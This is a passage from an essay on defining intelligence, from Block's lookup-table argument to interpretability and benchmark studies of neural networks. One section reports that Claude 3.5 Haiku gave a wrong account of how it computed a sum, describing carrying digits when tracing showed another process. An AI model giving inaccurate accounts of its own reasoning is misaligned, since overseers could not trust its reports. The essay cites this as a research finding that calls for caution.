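The argument works if the requirement limits the system's storage. Long multiplication and a large enough table of products give the same answers for every pair of two-digit numbers and differ only in their contents. Anyone who counts long multiplication as intelligent but excludes the table because it stores too much has accepted that intelligent and unintelligent systems can produce the same results. Requiring a minimum amount of work for each answer has the same consequence, since that requirement directly concerns the processing.

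A deadline would not distinguish the imagined table from a person, because the table can meet any deadline that a person can and can even store the pauses that a person would make. A limit on response time is a condition on behaviour, since anyone with a stopwatch can check whether a reply arrives within ten seconds. The table matches everything a person does during the hour, so no condition on behaviour during that hour will distinguish them.

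I think Block is right about this, but the word "psychologism" makes the concession sound larger than it is. We can measure a system's memory without knowing whether it reasons, plans or has beliefs. Block himself calls the condition in Dennett's amendment minimal. Someone who adopts a limit on storage has to give up the view that only results matter, but can still leave analytic capacities out of the definition.

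### Causes and effects

Legg and Hutter give the best reply in defense of judging intelligence by results. They agree that reasoning, planning and learning matter, and say that a person who lacked any of them would succeed in fewer environments. They therefore regard these capacities as implicit in their own definition, which measures how well an agent achieves goals. But they consider intelligence to be the effect of such capacities and don't require any particular set, since other agents might achieve their goals through capacities that humans don't have.

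They take the same view of understanding. If understanding improves an agent's performance in some well-defined situation, their measure already reflects it. If it makes no difference in any situation, they say it doesn't matter in practice, and they aren't sure how to define it.

One attraction of this reply is that it avoids counting analytic capacities twice. A school that gave marks for correct answers and extra marks for revising would reward revision twice, because revising had already improved the answers. The reply also lets us measure intelligence without first listing every analytic capacity.

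But good results imply inner capacities only if nothing else can produce those results. A lookup table can, and no minimum score on Legg and Hutter's measure would rule out every such table. Suppose a table copies an excellent agent's choices for a fixed number of steps, whatever the environment does, and then acts arbitrarily. It gets the same rewards as the agent up to that point. Since no environment gives more than 1 in total reward, the rewards it misses afterwards shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows. A large enough table can therefore come as close as we like to the agent's score. This would not trouble Legg and Hutter, because they care only about how well an agent performs.

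They would have more trouble reconciling it with what they say about children. They ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that the ability to deal with a difficult problem immediately comes from experience, not intelligence. Succeeding in the very long run may not take much intelligence either, since an agent could try a vast number of solutions. They judge intelligence by how quickly an agent adapts and learns. The giant table copies the choices of an agent that learns, but it doesn't learn anything itself, and the formula gives both the same score.

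In a footnote, Block suggests that "intelligence", like "measles", names a cause rather than its effects. Doctors used to recognise measles by its symptoms, but someone with the same rash doesn't have measles if the virus is absent. Similarly, if some cognitive structure explains why intelligent creatures respond sensibly, he thinks we should identify intelligence with that structure and not with the capacity to respond sensibly.

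No one has found a single structure that does this for all intelligent creatures, and Block's Martians suggest there may not be one. In this respect, intelligence is more like poison. Arsenic and snake venom are chemically very different, but we call both poisons because of what they do to the body. This comparison seems to favour Legg and Hutter.

But even poison has to work in a certain way. A swallowed razor blade may kill someone, but it isn't a poison, because it does its damage by cutting. So a word can name an effect, allow for many causes and still exclude some of them. Block needs this kind of definition for "intelligent".

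### Mechanism or disposition

Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. They consider whether it might instead be a mechanism, which they define as a set of parts and activities organised to produce something. They object that every difference in organisation would then make a different intelligence, yet people's brains differ, sometimes dramatically, without any difference in intelligence. An animal with a very different brain may also be as intelligent as a person at a particular task.

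Someone could answer that only the general outline of the mechanism matters. For example, we can describe a pump as a chamber that fills and empties, without saying whether it is made of muscle or steel. Barack and Jaegle raise three objections. First, an outline that omits enough detail may be no different from a disposition. Second, systems that behave with similar intelligence may have different outlines. Third, an outline of the agent leaves out its surroundings, which Barack and Jaegle regard as part of the intelligent system.

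The last objection will persuade only those who already accept their view about Otto, his notebook and the street grid. The other two are good reasons not to require one particular mechanism, but they give no reason against ruling some mechanisms out. We could accept that countless kinds of brain can support intelligence and still deny that looking up complete replies does.

A definition can also require something inside a system without prescribing a mechanism. Block mentions a proposal, which he credits to the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, that intelligence consists in having beliefs, desires and other mental states that change in certain ways in response to one another and to the senses. This doesn't require neurons, so a Martian without them could qualify. The conversation table probably wouldn't, since it seems to have no beliefs that could combine with one another, though McDermott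 would disagree.

Calling intelligence a disposition doesn't settle whether internal analytic capacities should count, because philosophers disagree about what dispositions are. According to Gilbert Ryle, whom Block quotes, a glass's brittleness is just the fact that it breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. If intelligence is like that, nothing inside the system can be part of it. But Barack and Jaegle think dispositions are grounded in the causal powers of systems. On their view, we can ask what gives a system its disposition to perform tasks, and whether some ways of having it are the wrong ones.

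### Definitions that require learning or novelty

Some definitions go further than a ban and say what an intelligent system must do besides getting good results. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited memory and processing power, may receive a new task at any moment, must handle it under time pressure, and can't refuse tasks because of their subject. Adapting means using past experience to prepare for the future.

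Wang judges adaptation by the attempt, whatever the result. A farmer who plants early because the last ten springs were mild has adapted, even if a late frost kills the crop. This is almost the reverse of defining intelligence by results. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", rather than failing to solve problems.

Learning efficiency is one of the six definitions that Chen compares. Its best-known advocate is the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at a game, one after fifty games and the other after fifty million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure, although a test of how well they now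 play would not show the difference.

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal by perceiving and thinking, and artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve one by computing. They would measure human intelligence with standardised tasks that are new to the person and have objectively correct answers.

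Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, takes the opposite view. He characterises intelligence by behaviour and keeps it separate from cognition and rationality. Many researchers believe that intelligence depends on manipulating internal representations of things in the world. Coelho Mollo treats this as a hypothesis about what underlies intelligence, to be examined separately from the definition.

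These definitions give different verdicts on the conversation table, on an expert that has stopped learning and on an unfamiliar kind of mind.

| What the definition requires | Conversation table | Expert that no longer learns | Unfamiliar mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Excluded | Excluded | Included if it adapts |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | No credit, if its store counts as prior knowledge | Credit goes to whatever acquired the skill | Included if it learns |
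| Capacity to achieve novel goals | Excluded, if "novel" means new to the system | Depends on what counts as novel | Included, if the definition is extended to it |
| Intelligent behaviour | Hard to exclude | Included if it behaves intelligently | Included if it behaves intelligently |

#### A table that seems to learn

The verdicts on the lookup table are less straightforward than they look. Suppose the judge spends ten minutes teaching it a guessing game she has just invented, then plays against it. The programmers have already written a sensible reply to everything she could type. In the stored conversation, Aunt Bertha misunderstands a rule, loses the first round and then starts playing well. Someone who measured learning only by the transcript would conclude that the table learns fast.

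To deny this, we have to consider what the table contained before the test. Its replies about the game were already there, so it acquired no skill, and the game was new only to the judge. Wang can say that the table had all the knowledge and resources it needed for the hour, so it had nothing to adapt to. Each of these answers excludes the table because of its contents. So Block's argument about concessions also applies to definitions based on learning and novelty, if their supporters use them to exclude the table.

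The version of the table that picks a stored conversation at random may answer the same question differently on different days. This doesn't help it meet Wang's definition either, since he expects the solutions to change because of the system's experience, and these changes are arbitrary.

A definition by behaviour does not allow this solution, since the table behaves like a person throughout the test. Coelho Mollo's distinctions might make this easier to accept. If intelligence and cognition are different, someone could say the table is intelligent but has no cognition. That would satisfy people who wanted a separate score for inner capacities, but not those who think the table has no intelligence.

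#### An expert that has stopped learning

A chess program that has finished its training and will never change can beat every human player, often in positions it has never encountered. Wang would call its ability "instinct", his word for any fixed way of turning problems into solutions. But he expects an instinctive system to be simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one when the environment hardly changes.

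This puts the program in the same class as the classroom square, even though only the program generalises. Working out an answer is a different ability from learning from experience, and a definition that requires learning ignores the ability to work out answers in any system that can't learn. The result seems harsher for a person. If a grandmaster lost the ability to improve but still found brilliant moves in unfamiliar positions, few people would stop calling her play intelligent. Wang could reply that the grandmaster has too little time to consider every continuation and does the best she can with what she knows, but the same is true of the program.

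Chollet's account is more natural in the program's case. The program's skill reflects the intelligence of the process that produced it, just as a novel shows how well its author can write even though the novel can't write anything itself. The comparison works less well for the grandmaster, because she both acquired the skill and now uses it.

Under Gignac and Szodorai's definition, whether the program is intelligent depends on what counts as a novel goal. If every new position counts, the program does extremely well, but a calculator also achieves a novel goal whenever it multiplies numbers it hasn't multiplied before. If only a new kind of goal counts, such as playing a different game, the program can achieve none. In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence pointed to "artificial achievement and expertise" more than to artificial intelligence. They were judging the systems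 and tests of the time, so we can't infer from their conclusion how later systems would do on goals that were new to them.

#### Minds unlike ours

Wang holds that a definition of intelligence must allow for animals, groups and extraterrestrials, so he avoids features that only humans have. Under his definition, an ant colony could count as intelligent if it adapted to its own experience, but a species that adapted only by evolution could not, because the changes must happen within the lifetime of a single system.

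Gignac and Szodorai give one definition for people and another for artificial systems, so neither covers Martians. We could easily write a third for Martians, but someone would have to decide which of their inner processes corresponded to perceiving and thinking. Coelho Mollo's approach avoids this problem, since we could judge Martians' behaviour before finding out whether they had internal representations.

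Requiring a system to learn can also exclude minds for a questionable reason. Suppose Martians hatch with all the knowledge and methods they will ever have. They never improve with practice, but they can work out proofs of theorems that no Martian has considered before. By Wang's definition they run on instinct, and by Chollet's most of the credit belongs to the evolutionary process that gave them their abilities. Humans have to learn mathematics, so we easily assume that any intelligent creature would have to learn it too. Block's ban on looking up complete replies does not depend on that assumption, and it would not exclude the Martians, because they work out their proofs themselves.

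## Stored answers and general procedures in neural networks

Block designed his conversation table, so he knows how it finds its replies. A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the network's outputs fit the examples it receives. Nobody writes the network's answers or rules, so researchers must test it or look inside to find out whether it stores answers, works them out, or does some of each.

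Some of the earliest detailed findings came from modular addition, or clock arithmetic. On a clock with 113 numbers, 70 + 60 is 17, because the count returns to 0 after 112. Researchers train a small network on some of the 12,769 possible sums and test it on the rest. At first the network gets only its training sums right, as a partial lookup table would. After much more training, its score on the other sums rises sharply, an effect known as grokking.

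Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed such a network. It had learnt to represent numbers as positions on a circle and to add a number by rotating through an angle. They divide training into three phases, in which the network memorises answers, then builds up the general method alongside them, and finally loses the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, explains that the memorised answers interfere with the general method until late in training. For a time, then, the network contains most of a procedure but still lacks the capability. An examiner who inspected the network's internals during that time could predict its success before its test scores began to improve.

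Neural networks can learn different procedures for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) mentions earlier work in which different training settings led to quite different mechanisms for modular addition.

### A table inside a procedure

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger network, Claude 3.5 Haiku, made by their employer, Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced how the features activated one another, then checked their conclusions by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

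One of their examples is how Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. Two paths run side by side:

- On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough path could be wrong by as much as 4 in either direction and the answer would still be right, because the next numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105.

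Lindsey and colleagues describe the features on the exact path as a "lookup table", because the model has memorised how single digits add up. A table of 100 digit pairs therefore helps compute all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A pupil who recalls 7 × 8 while doing long multiplication uses a memorised multiplication table in the same way. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar split, in which some parts of a model estimate the size of the answer and others work out details such as whether it is even or odd.

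Haiku also uses the feature for 6 and 9 in text that contains no written sum. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 also responds to a table of astronomical measurements in which a period starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes.

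McDermott's unrolled Aunt Bertha has her husband's name written separately into each reply. Haiku instead stores a sum once and uses it in many tasks, much as a person uses a belief. Block's objection to the conversation table therefore has little force against this part of Haiku, even though it is a table.

A model can also store an answer and work it out at the same time. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but it also has a shortcut that skips the middle step. When researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step route therefore affects the answer, even though a reader couldn't tell it from the shortcut in a transcript.

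Haiku gave a wrong explanation when someone asked how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the researchers traced the computation in that conversation and found the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learnt to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learnt to do addition separately.

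These findings describe Haiku's inner process and don't show how well it adds longer numbers. They also may not be typical of the model, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their examples from those successes.

### How much a network can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training networks on random strings. Each string had 64 symbols, each drawn at random from a set of 2,048. A symbol takes 11 bits to specify, so a string takes 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits they could save by using the network's predictions to compress the strings. Any saving had to come from memory, because random strings have no patterns to learn.

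The saving rose as Morris and colleagues added more strings, then levelled off. For a network with 6.86 million parameters, the saving levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Across networks with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, it averaged 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.8 with 32-bit parameters. Their overall estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter.

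Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary text, which contains patterns. The networks memorised passages until their storage was full, and only then got better at predicting text they hadn't seen. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can't store every passage separately has to share information between passages. If so, limited storage encourages the reuse that makes a system compact. When trained on enough text, the networks completed passages from their training hardly more often than new ones, so a network that reproduces a training passage hasn't necessarily stored it.

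Suppose a network had a trillion parameters and stored 3.6 bits in each:

1. It could store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes.
2. The base-2 logarithm of 3.6 trillion is about 42.
3. By Shieber's rule that each character of English adds about one bit, there are about 2⁴² different messages of 42 characters. A table needs at least one bit for each, so it would run out of room at about that length.

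The question "What did you think of the film last night?" is 42 characters long. In practice, the table would fail at even shorter questions, since one bit can only store a yes or a no. If each reply took 42 bits, the limit would be about 36 characters.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter may not hold for such a large network, which would have 50,000 times as many parameters as the largest in the experiment on random strings. It is also a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to store the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the same method to another family of networks and finds only about 0.8 bits per parameter. These uncertainties make little difference to the limit, because it grows with the logarithm of the network's capacity. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the limit would be 40 characters instead of 42, and if the network could use all 16 bits of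 every parameter, it would be 44.

Language models give sensible answers to questions that are thousands of characters long, so they can't be complete tables of everything a user might type. The calculation applies only to a table with a separate entry for every whole message, so it doesn't rule out partial storage combined with rules. Haiku's digit table, for example, has 100 entries and can help with a sum in a message of any length, once other parts of the model have picked out the digits.

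A network could also store answers to common questions and use rules for the rest. At one bit per character, 3.6 trillion bits is enough for about 750 billion words, so there would be plenty of room for the answers to published tests. Choi's intelligence density can't distinguish the two methods, because he counts all of a network's parameters, whether they hold answers or rules.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

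A network that does well on new cases may be using a method that nobody expected. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict planets' next positions. The training data were 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different simulated solar system. In solar systems that were not in the training data, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

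The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, from geometrical patterns such as the ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with a law that applies to much else besides. It says that the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

To test whether the network had learnt anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on the forces acting on planets. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional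 to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions recovered Newton's law every time. The comparison is a little unfair to the network, which was trained only on positions. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has very little effect on its orbit, so the training did little to make the network track it. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas leave out the distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

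Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it relied on rules of thumb for particular tasks. They found something similar in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. These networks usually chose legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places. Many of these incorrect boards allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The network had recovered enough of the board for its original task but little more.

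The network still has the capability to predict orbits, but it lacks the capability to calculate forces, which is a different task. A physicist who can do one can usually do the other, because both follow from the same law, but we can't assume this of a network.

The evidence about how the network predicted the orbits is less direct. Further training changes a network, so the experiment shows only what it readily learns next. Vafa and colleagues chose this approach partly because the inner workings of large networks are hard to interpret.

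### Right answers from unintended rules

Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles of this kind that involve ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

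Researchers gave the puzzles to three AI models as grids of numbers, with a number for each colour. OpenAI's o3 got up to 77% right, compared with 73% for people who saw the puzzles as pictures. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended. When o3 could also run computer code, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. About 7% of people's correct answers did, although the researchers couldn't classify roughly 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers.

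In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the numbers that appear least often and choosing the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour. If a row contains colours 2, 5 and 8, in that order, both rules give 5. If the row is 5, 2, 8, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. If the task is to find the middle colour in any row, a model that uses this rule lacks the capability, and an examiner who knows the rule can tell which row to try next.

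Scores can also understate a model's ability. When o3 saw the puzzles as pictures, it often found the intended rule but failed to apply it. It stated the rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%.

Haiku's false account of its addition is a reason to be careful with the rules that models state. Beger and colleagues checked the stated rules against the models' grids, and they matched in over 90% of the cases examined. But Haiku's account would pass the same check, because carrying the 1 does give 95. The check is more convincing when the rule is odd or wrong and the grid follows it anyway, since a model using the intended rule would not be expected to produce that grid. The stated rules also varied across three runs of 48 puzzles, with a model's rule falling into the same category every time for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles.

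Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested how consistently models apply a rule. They generated 1,600 new puzzles and checked them all by hand. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, so one lucky answer has little effect on the results. They used models that anyone can download, which made the results reproducible but left out the leading commercial systems.

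The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Both figures would have been about 63% if it had solved either all ten grids or none in each puzzle. If it had had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. It probably found many rules that were partly right, or made mistakes in applying good rules. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to be the main reason it missed grids, since at least one model solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles.

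A small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch did much better with more examples. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each puzzle, and in 58% when given 24.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar patterns of activity, even when their rules and layouts were very different. A puzzle's pattern was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of a puzzle with a different one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity reduced this only to 72%. So the model seems to represent general operations but still can't apply them reliably. They point out that this is only a correlation, and they haven't shown that the model uses these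 patterns to solve the puzzles.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The models that Beger and colleagues tested are no longer the strongest, and newer ones have done very well on a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how each game responds and what the goal is, then plan a way to reach it. People can solve all the games.

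In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on the same set of games. The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve Astra's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

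| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness matters more than the reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's scores.

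The right measure of Astra's capability depends on which conditions we count as suitable. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it seems reasonable to let Astra do the same. The adapter preserves Astra's own reasoning and doesn't supply rules or solutions. The 99.9% score is therefore good evidence that Astra can learn and play these games when it keeps its memory. The 62.7% score shows how well it plays when it has to write down everything it will need later. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed under those conditions too, and uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies.

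Astra also learnt the games efficiently. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra is unlikely to have succeeded by blind trial and error with so few actions, though it may have trained on similar games.

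This complicates the idea of an expert that has stopped learning. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it plays, so in one sense Astra had stopped learning before the test began. But it worked out the rules of each new game from experience and used them to plan. Anyone who thinks intelligence requires learning would have to say whether that learning must change the parameters, or whether learning that lasts for a single game is enough.

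Astra's notes give some evidence about its inner process. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes give the rules of a game or a plan with several steps. The notes are better evidence than Haiku's explanation of its sum, because they aren't accounts that someone asked for afterwards. With the Standard harness, Astra has to rely on them to remember earlier moves. But they don't show how Astra arrived at a rule before writing it down.

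ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so outsiders know least about how Astra plays in the condition where it scores best. ARC Prize also doesn't claim that these scores make Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real problems lack.
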